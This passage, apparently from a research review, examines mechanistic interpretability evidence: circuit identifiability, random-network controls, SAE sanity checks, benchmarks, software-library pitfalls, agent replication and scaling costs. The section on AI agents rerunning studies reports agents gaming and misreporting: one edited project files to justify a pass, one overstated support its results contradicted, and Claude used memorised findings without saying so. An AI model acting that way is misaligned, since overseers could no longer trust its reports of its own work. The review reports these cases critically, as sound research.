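One reply is that explanations do not need to be unique. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two circuits both let researchers predict and control what a model will do, choosing between them may be unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers say what the explanation is for. They point out that Wu and colleagues similarly defended trained subspaces as useful for prediction and control.

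The comparison with mechanics works only if the explanations agree on everything that matters. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, while two circuits may agree only on the tests that somebody has run. In the three-input network, each circuit predicts the output perfectly, but an engineer who knew only about the first and disabled it would not change the behaviour. Either circuit would be enough to predict answers to ordinary inputs, but missing one is a serious error when the goal is to remove a behaviour or certify that a model cannot produce it.

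### Networks that have learned nothing

A method can also produce an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

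*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with BERT, an early language model, after setting all its weights at random. Across 300 film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but the classifier's accuracy is real, because a random network still passes on information about the words in its input. That accuracy is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment.

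The obvious control is to run the same analysis on a trained network and on randomised copies of it. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomised copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/21, just under 5%.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge which highlighted words activated the feature.

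Random networks scored lower than trained ones in the smallest model, but in the largest the scores overlapped. As a further control, the team gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random networks scored well because each word still had a consistent representation, which the SAE could find.

A simple additional measure, the range of tokens each feature responds to, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a good average description score is not evidence of learned computation, since a feature for a single word is easy to describe. Given this difference in token range, they do not claim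 that SAEs fail on trained models.

### Random parts inside the SAE

In a later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B under three restrictions. One fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values, one fixed the encoder, and one let the decoder directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that this tests a different source of apparent interpretability from randomising the model.

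With the loosest restriction, the average description score was slightly lower than for an ordinary SAE (0.88 versus 0.90), as was explained variance (0.79 versus 0.85). The restricted SAEs did just as well as ordinary ones on a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a direction can change a lot during training and still have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point. It can, for example, have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to that starting point. The encoder was also free to learn. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the editing score was 0.57–0.62 instead of 0.72–0.74.

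With an average of 225 active features, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with completely random directions was as accurate as an ordinary one at finding a concept with a single feature. Both reached 70%. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. A paper that reports one feature matching one concept therefore needs a random SAE as a control.

### Tests with a known answer

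Tests on random networks can expose a method's false positives, but they cannot show whether it finds a mechanism that exists. To test that, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. They can compile a program directly into a transformer's weights, or train a network so that chosen components carry out chosen steps, as in InterpBench, a collection of small models.

The MIB benchmark includes a model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit. It scores each discovery method by the probability that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5.

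| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with corrupted-prompt activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge individually | 0.28 |

The last result is surprising because the other methods approximate what individual patching measures exactly. The benchmark's designers used fewer examples for individual patching because it is slow. They also note that the effect of ablating one edge may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

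The ranking does not carry over to ordinary models. EAP with mean ablation beats EAP-IG on inputs here, but does much worse on IOI in GPT-2 small, where the gap between its circuits and the full model averages 0.29, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. This is partly because the GPT-2 test ablates with activations from corrupted prompts, which favours methods that use the same ablation. Also, only the first test checks whether the edges are right.

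People design these networks to have a clear answer. Their tasks are simple, and they may lack the backup heads and overlapping features that make language models difficult. If a method fails on such a network, that is strong evidence against it, but success doesn't show that it will work on a language model. Even the known answer can need interpretation, because InterpBench defines its circuits by components, and copying its list of edges can leave out connections that the components use.

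Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs using artificial activations. They generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, TopK found 43% and the other three types found 7–9%, mainly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

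TopK's advantage may depend on knowing the right sparsity. In another artificial test that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, it recovered 98.4% of features at $k = 20$ but only 23.4% at $k = 50$. The results also give a reason for caution about treating stability across seeds as a measure of correctness. JumpReLU features were more stable than TopK features in the GPT-2 comparison described earlier, but JumpReLU recovered far fewer of the true features here. The two experiments used different data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

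### What the MIB benchmark measures

MIB is a common test for interpretability methods on models for which the correct explanation is not known. It covers four ordinary models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, and tasks including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Its circuit track scores circuit-discovery methods with CMD and CPR, described earlier. In its original comparison, EAP-IG on inputs did best on average.

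In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the standings of ten methods that four teams entered in a competition. They scored the methods on private test data, which for IOI included names absent from the public data. Lower is better for CMD, the distance between circuit and model, and higher is better for CPR, which measures how strongly the circuit favours the right answer.

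| Method | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen | CPR, IOI in GPT-2 | CPR, multiple choice in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.19 |
| EAP-IG with stricter edge selection | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.04 |

The method in the third row averages the scores of three EAP variants and a method that learns which edges to prune. The method in the last row resamples the data and drops edges whose effect changes sign, then balances helpful edges against those with large effects of either sign. The averaging method did best on CPR, and the resampling method did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. The averaging method has results for only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, and nobody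 compared running times.

On IOI, the leading methods are now within 0.01 or 0.02 of each other on CMD, so the benchmark can hardly separate them. It also does not measure whether they select the same edges. Two methods could get the same score with circuits that have little in common, which is the identifiability problem.

### Finding variables instead of circuits

MIB's second track starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The researcher proposes where the model stores this variable, then copies that part of the activation from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into the run on 17 + 25. If the proposal is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

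The track compares several ways of dividing up an activation. Distributed alignment search trains new directions to fit the hypothesis. Other methods select from existing parts, which can be SAE features or neurons (here, the individual numbers in the activation). The table shows the percentage of correct interventions in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers.

| Parts of the activation | Position of the right option | Continent of a city | Carried 1 |
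|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directions | 77 | 75 | 31 |
| Plain neurons | 63 | 66 | 33 |
| SAE features | 51 | 64 | 32 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 48 | 29 |

Plain neurons scored higher than SAE features in all 16 comparisons across Gemma and Llama, although by only one point in two of them. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the same training procedure selected the neurons and the features. SAEs could still be useful when researchers do not yet have a hypothesis to test. Every method scored at chance on the carried 1 in Gemma, so the model may not use such a variable at all.

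In the competition, one team achieved large gains on this track, partly by using non-linear mappings. These gains need to be compared with results from a random network, because Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even in a block with random weights, and a non-linear mapping is more flexible than a direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a sufficiently flexible mapping can pass interchange tests even when the network does not implement the hypothesis.

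### Scores that favour the worse circuit

Benchmarks and discovery programs both rely on the assumption that a better circuit will get a better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using four published circuits and ten InterpBench models. They made same-sized alternatives to each circuit by replacing some of its components with others from outside it. They compared pairs of circuits by a faithfulness score, based on how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's, and by how often each circuit gave acceptable answers on new prompts. For most tasks, an acceptable answer was the same answer the full model gave. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

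The table shows the misranked share of pairs of altered circuits, by the ablation used in the faithfulness score.

| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python docstrings | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For the greater-than task, choosing a circuit by its score under zero ablation is about as good as choosing at random, and wrong choices lose an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy. Under resampling, wrong choices are rarer and lose an average of 1 to 4 points. Among circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth program had found, scores under resampling misranked 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the program.

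Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to ablation, which changes the inputs to the remaining components. A circuit can then score well because it still works with the replacement values. When the team restored selected activations from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96. But they had selected these cases, so the result does not show how much of the problem ablation causes.

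The experiment's test on new prompts also used resampling, so it favours the resampling score over the other two. The test also measures only how many answers a circuit reproduces, and a circuit that reproduces more is not necessarily closer to the model's mechanism. The InterpBench results partly address this problem. When one circuit in the pair was the known one, resampling misranked at most 9.3% of pairs, with average losses below 0.4 points, while zero ablation misranked up to 77%. A better search program would not fix these misrankings, since it would find the circuits that the score wrongly favours.

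### Stating the assumptions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they considered, how much error remains, and how uncertain the result is. It also recommends that they compare the result with randomised networks, analyse whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report all of them if it supports several.

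Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, focus on how researchers get from a finding to a claim. Information that a researcher can read from an activation may play no part in the model's answer. A component may affect the answer in any of several ways, so ablating it does not show what it does. Knowing what each component does still does not show how the components depend on one another. The paper also treats the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test, and recommends checking which parts of an explanation still hold when the seed or model changes.

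An example from neuroscience shows why the second step is difficult. Suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disrupts other regions that produce the song. A large drop in performance after ablating an attention head could likewise come from disturbing the components that depend on it.

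For a circuit like IOI, these proposals would require researchers to predict what each head should do under a new intervention before running it. Researchers would also have to search for a second circuit of the same size that scores equally well, and separate the edges that all good circuits share from those that other edges can replace. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose similar standards for SAE features. They consider a label weak evidence if it is based only on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and they ask for tests on similar texts that should not activate the feature.

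Many of the controls take little computation, such as shuffling labels, rotating one layer's activations, or bootstrapping, which can reuse saved activations. Controls that require training a new SAE take more. Each SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, which is manageable for a model with 2 billion parameters.

The hardest requirement to meet is the identifiability analysis, because neither proposal provides a way to do it in a large model. Finding a second, equally good circuit proves that the first is not unique, but failing to find one does little to show that the first is unique. Researchers could report how hard they searched and which alternatives they ruled out. They can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The proposal relies on readers to notice this once the choice is stated, and it exempts exploratory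 research, where much of the field's work begins.

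## What happens when other teams and other software repeat the work

Reading or replacing an activation inside a language model takes a lot of code, so most researchers use a shared library. Because the library determines exactly what they record, two teams using different libraries can get different numbers from the same model and procedure.

### Rewritten models and wrapped models

Most open models run on the Transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts model weights and code. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, originally replaced that code with one standard implementation for all supported models, so the same line would fetch the same activation in GPT-2 or Llama. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes nnsight, which instead keeps the original code and attaches hooks to it (points where a researcher's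 code can read or change a value as the model runs). SAELens trains SAEs and loads published ones, and it can take activations from TransformerLens.

Dumas (2025) explains that both approaches have drawbacks. Rewriting a model takes manual work for each architecture and can introduce small numerical differences. Wrapping the original preserves its behaviour, but the same part has different names in different models. Dumas's library, nnterp, builds on nnsight and standardises these names for more than 50 models. At its release, it could not yet read attention patterns in four kinds of model, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

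TransformerLens has since switched to wrapping Hugging Face models. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that any divergence from the Hugging Face version had been "a latent source of bugs" and that support for new models lagged behind the field. Version 3 supports 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2. Support for models that are not ordinary transformers, such as Mamba, is still preliminary.

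### The same predictions from different activations

Earlier versions of TransformerLens also adjusted a model's weights on loading, in ways that keep its predictions but change the numbers inside.

Folding merges two multiplications into one. Suppose a normalisation step multiplies a value by a learned scale of 2, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 3. The library sets the scale to 1 and the weight to 6. The result is the same, but the value between the two steps is half as large.

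GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the residual stream before each component reads it, so the library can do this centring earlier, when components write to the stream, without changing the input to later components. However, centring does change the vectors in the stream. For example, (4, 1, 1) becomes (2, −1, −1), and the two vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.58. This three-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, but an SAE trained on one version of the model could still receive inputs from the other that are unlike those it was trained on.

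The library also centres the logits by subtracting their mean, so logits of 5, 3 and 1 become 2, 0 and −2. This leaves logit differences and probabilities unchanged, but it may change a score that uses individual logits. One study of arithmetic neurons divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit. If the right answer's logit were 3 in this example, the score would be 0.6 before centring and 0 after.

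Version 3 of TransformerLens leaves the weights as they are unless the user asks for the old adjustments. According to its *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, direct logit attribution, which divides a logit among the components that contributed to it, gives wrong answers on unadjusted weights. The migration guide therefore tells users of such methods to add one line after loading the model. A team that upgrades and forgets the line may get different attributions without an error message.

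### When software changed a result

The clearest documented case concerns a cross-layer transcoder. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found that software behind an earlier paper by the same author had read activations from the wrong place, after the MLP block. The software showed features for rhyming words as active at the end of the prompt, but their activations were exactly zero at the place the transcoder was trained to read from.

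A Hugging Face update caused a more widespread problem. From version 4.54 of its library, layers in Qwen and Llama models returned a plain array of activations instead of a list containing that array. Code that took the first item of the list to get all the activations now got only those for the first prompt. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but gives no count and names no affected papers. The tests that nnterp runs whenever it loads a model caught the problem on the first day.

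Numerical precision seems to matter less. Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, sends each token to a few of several alternative MLP blocks, so a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different block. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the half-precision logits from its version of Mixtral differed from the original model's with a standard deviation of about 0.002. For comparison, the average logit difference in the original IOI study was 3.56. Separate implementations can also agree closely. Jacopin compared a new transcoder program with circuit-tracer and found that all 90 top features matched, with activations differing by at most about one part in a million.

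No published study appears to have run the same analyses through several libraries and counted how often the conclusions changed, so the evidence that software affects results consists mostly of individual bugs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's tools, recorded whether each had open-source code but did not assess the quality of the research. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that combines loading, intervention and evaluation in one pipeline, and demonstrates it by reproducing two established studies.

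### What outsiders can repeat

Open weights let two teams examine the same attention head, and released code lets the second team see settings that the paper omits. With nnsight, researchers can save an experiment as a file, separate from the code that runs the model. Another group can then repeat the experiment without its own cluster by sending the file to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared computing service designed for models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

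Published SAE collections such as Gemma Scope let teams refer to the same feature by number without training their own SAEs. A replication should also test whether a retrained SAE would contain that feature, and two teams that agree about a Gemma Scope feature have not shown this.

None of this is available for a closed model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic found plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for one rhyming word and added those for another, and reported that this changed the rhyme only when done at the newline before the line began. Jacopin tried the intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open transcoders and one consumer graphics card.

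In all seven combinations that Jacopin tested, the intervention worked at a single position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, and never at the newline. The added word became probable enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had their largest effects at the end of the prompt, though these were much smaller, so the position alone is not evidence of planning.

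These prompts left the model only one word to write, so Jacopin also ended them at the newline and let the models write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the added word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the intervention did not redirect the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced Gemma's entire residual stream at the newline with the one from a poem that had a different rhyme, a method that requires no transcoder. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. In the original study's test on 25 poems, adding a planned word made the line end with it 70% of the time.

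Jacopin does not treat this as a refutation. Haiku is probably 100 to 1,000 times larger than these models, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning becomes stronger with scale. The original study does not report how strongly it amplified the features, and in the open models the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one model, choosing a different feature to add raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability. The replacement test makes a poor transcoder an unlikely explanation for Gemma, but only someone with access to Haiku can run the test on Haiku.

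### AI agents that rerun studies

Reviewers rarely have time to replicate a project. Human experts working with Bai and colleagues took an average of 3.35 hours to check one human-written project. The team's AI agent usually took about an hour to check a human-written project and less than 30 minutes to check an agent-written one.

The sample of 30 consisted of ten replications of known results by an AI agent, ten open-ended investigations by an AI agent, and ten published human projects. The checks covered coherence (whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together), reproducibility, and generalisability to new models or data. At least one coherence check failed in 80% of projects, one reproducibility check in 93%, and one generalisability check in 10%. The individual checks are more informative:

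| Check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Key results include a measure of uncertainty | 80% |
| All the code runs without errors | 73% |
| The code correctly computes what the project describes | 67% |
| The project carries out every step of its plan | 23% |
| The project justifies its main choices and conclusions | 23% |
| Rerun numbers are within 5% of the originals | 37% |
| Rerun conclusions match the originals | 3% |
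| The finding holds in a new model | 10% |
| The finding holds on new data | 3% |

Reruns often changed the numbers but almost never the conclusions. This is more encouraging than it looks from the 93% figure, because the agents that wrote many of these projects often hit an error and fixed it in the next block of code. The low failure rate for generalisability is weaker evidence, because one successful example was enough to pass and the evaluating agent had up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

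The agent agreed with human experts on 89% of coherence checks and 81% of checks in each of the other two groups. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, plus 51 that they did not. When it could read only the final report and could not run the code, agreement on reproducibility fell to 26%. However, the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one checked each project. In early trials, the agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

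*Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that conducts interpretability research and tests its ability to reproduce 16 recent papers. The system did better than two other AI systems, but the comparison measures how well the systems work, not how many of the papers have findings that can be reproduced.

An agent's agreement with the literature can mislead. In the study by Bai and colleagues, one agent replicating the IOI study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent may have remembered the published conclusion.

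### Agreement with experts

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The circuits covered IOI in two models, greater-than, acronyms, the colours of objects, and tracking which object is in which box. The agent proposed hypotheses and tested them by patching, viewing attention patterns and reading intermediate predictions. It made an average of 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

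The agent's answers were often close to the experts'. But a simpler system, in which Claude answered in one pass from a fixed set of results, did about as well. The scoring did not reward the agent for testing its hypotheses on new prompts.

The reference answers were also unreliable. An earlier study had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find this pattern. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases, so an agent could lose marks for describing the head accurately.

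Claude had also memorised at least one of the papers. When asked about the IOI circuit, it listed specific heads and their roles without running any experiments. A reader of its reports could easily have missed the memorisation, because during the analysis Claude did not mention recognising the task and mostly avoided the paper's terms. For the box-tracking task, it could guess an algorithm much like the published one without experiments.

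The team mixed the experimental data with shuffled data to test whether the IOI results depended on memory alone. Accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so Claude did use the evidence. Accuracy barely dropped when less was shuffled, which could mean that Claude supplemented the data from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

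Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The team separately swapped the weights that determine where each head attends (query and key, QK) and those that determine what it copies (output and value, OV). The distance between two heads is

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_{QK} + d_{OV})$$

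where each $d$ measures how much the swap changes the model's output probabilities. The silhouette score then rates a grouping of heads. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores for five of the circuits.

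| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones every time, which is independent evidence that the heads in each class behave alike. It does not show that the classes are described correctly, because a group would get the same score with a wrong description. Backup heads could also hide the effect of a swap. Groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the published ones, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 small to 0.03 for IOI in Pythia.

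### Mechanisms that recur in other models

Induction heads are the best-established recurring mechanism. When a token appears a second time, they attend to what followed it the first time and predict the same continuation. Trott, reviewing earlier research, notes that these heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and that they work together with previous-token heads. Repeating earlier sequences in this way helps predict almost any text, which may be why so many models learn to do it.

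In Trott's own data on Pythia, previous-token heads developed similarly across seeds and model sizes. The growth of their attention to the previous token during training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same model size and at 0.95 between sizes. This attention appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, however, the heads formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not show that the models use them in the same way.

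Other heads vary more. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for most of them and five for the models the size of GPT-2 small. They compared attention patterns on 100 prompts to pair each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other model. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 is a generous estimate, because each head was compared only with its best match.

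In the deeper models, the least stable layer was usually 40% to 80% of the way through the network. The induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are in that range in GPT-2 small, so a retrained GPT-2 might solve the task with noticeably different heads. Training with AdamW, an algorithm that keeps weights small, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable with almost no change in performance. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, although Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it.

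### IOI outside GPT-2 small

Researchers have looked for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in several other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reproduced the general procedure in GPT-2 medium, but with one active negative mover head instead of the two in GPT-2 small. That head seems to lower the score of the repeated name directly, whereas the two in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. The paper also describes part of the circuit as a more general procedure for copying from a list of options, so the circuit's name may be too narrow.

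The Pythia-160M circuit that Haklay and colleagues used has 14 heads in seven groups, including the doubtful previous-token head. Circuits are harder to compare in newer designs. *Architecture, Not Scale* includes Qwen2.5-0.5B, where each layer has 14 sets of queries but only two sets of keys and values. Several heads therefore share the same keys, and patching those keys changes all of these heads at once. A head count for such a circuit is not quite comparable to one for GPT-2.

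### Which claims have independent support

Separate teams have repeatedly found simple attention behaviours, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence, across many models and seeds. More than one team has also found support for the general IOI procedure, in more than one model, but the number of heads and their exact roles vary.

Some precise measurements have also held up, mainly in GPT-2 small, where anyone can rerun the experiment. They include the subspace-patching results and the original faithfulness score for the IOI circuit.

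Only Anthropic's work supports the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The reproduction of the Dallas result in Gemma was not fully independent, and it does not confirm the details in Haiku. The claim that Haiku commits to a rhyme at the newline has even less outside support, because the behavior did not appear in the most direct test in open models. Many labels for individual heads and features also come from a single team, and the Pythia head shows that such a label can fail a simple check on ordinary text.

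## What becomes harder as models grow

Much of the evidence so far comes from GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters (learned numbers). Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B has more than 3,000 times as many. Some of the difficulty at that size is the computing time required, which approximations and better hardware can reduce, but other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.

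### The cost of patching every edge

Méloux and colleagues calculate that patching every edge exactly takes about two model runs per edge per prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 1,000 prompts take about 65 million runs.

The number of edges grows with the square of the number of heads. An earlier head can feed a later one through its query, key or value, which gives three edges for almost every pair of heads. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer has $LH$ heads and about $(LH)^2/2$ pairs, so

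$$\text{edges} \approx \tfrac{3}{2}(LH)^2$$

For GPT-2 small this gives 31,104 edges, close to the exact count. The table uses exact counts, which also include the MLP blocks, the token vectors and the output. In Llama 3.1 405B, each group of 16 heads shares its keys and values, which reduces the number of edges from 391 million to 147 million.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges | Runs for 1,000 prompts |
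|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | 65 million |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 80 | 64 | 39.7 million | 79 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 147 million | 295 billion |

Each run also takes more arithmetic in a larger model. A run of Chinchilla takes roughly 600 times as much as a run of GPT-2 small, and Chinchilla has many more edges, so patching all of them would take roughly 700,000 times as much.

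With gradient estimates, the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) takes three passes per prompt pair, or 3,000 for 1,000 pairs in any of these models. Exact patching takes about 22,000 times as many in GPT-2 small and 26 million times as many in Chinchilla. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) takes a few times as many passes as EAP.

Estimated scores are also harder to check in larger models. Because exact scores require so much computation, Méloux and colleagues calculated them only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks. They therefore could not measure how much variation the approximation added in the larger Llama models.

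### The cost of sparse autoencoders

The encoder and decoder vectors of an SAE feature are each as long as the activation the SAE reads. Leaving out some small terms,

$$\text{parameters} \approx 2 \times \text{width} \times \text{features}$$

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B is 16,384 numbers wide. An SAE with $2^{20}$ features (about a million) would have 2 × 16,384 × 1,048,576 parameters, or about 34 billion. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. SAEs for all 126 layers would have 4.3 trillion parameters in total, over ten times as many as the model itself.

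A million features may be too few for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. An SAE of that size would need 1.1 trillion parameters for a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

Cross-layer transcoders need even more parameters because each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. With a million features per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for this model would have about 140 trillion parameters.

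### Circuit analysis in a 70-billion-parameter model

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the methods developed on small models to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The team used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter of the right option, and 32% when scored on the text of the answer. The large version scored 68% by letter. The smaller model therefore could not match an answer to its letter. The team studied only this matching step, not how the model knows the answer.

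They proceeded as follows:

1. They calculated how much each of the 5,200 heads and MLP blocks contributed directly to the right letter's logit, averaged over 128 prompts. The logits are a sum of contributions, so one run per prompt was enough for all components.
2. They kept the 45 components that supplied 80% of the positive contributions: 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks.
3. They copied the activations of all 45 from one prompt into another with a different right answer. This recovered most of the model's performance on the first prompt's answer.
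4. They sorted the heads by where they attend. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output.

The tools for finding components worked at this size, but the team only partly explained what the heads compute. They compressed the queries and keys of the correct letter heads to three dimensions without harming performance, and suspected that these dimensions represent "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should still work when the labels change. Changing the punctuation between options made no significant difference, but with random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads did not seem to contribute at all, although Chinchilla itself also did poorly on this version.

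The team also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched.

These gaps are hard to attribute to model size, because the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is also incomplete, and nobody can repeat the Chinchilla analysis in a smaller version that cannot do the task. The Chinchilla study also covers only the end of the computation. It is good evidence that researchers can find important components in a large model, but it does not show that they can explain a whole behaviour.

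### Autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, two companies trained SAEs on their commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They found features for people, places, sarcasm, errors in code, and safety-related topics such as deception. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Strengthening or weakening a feature could change the model's behaviour in the expected way.

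Each SAE used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones.

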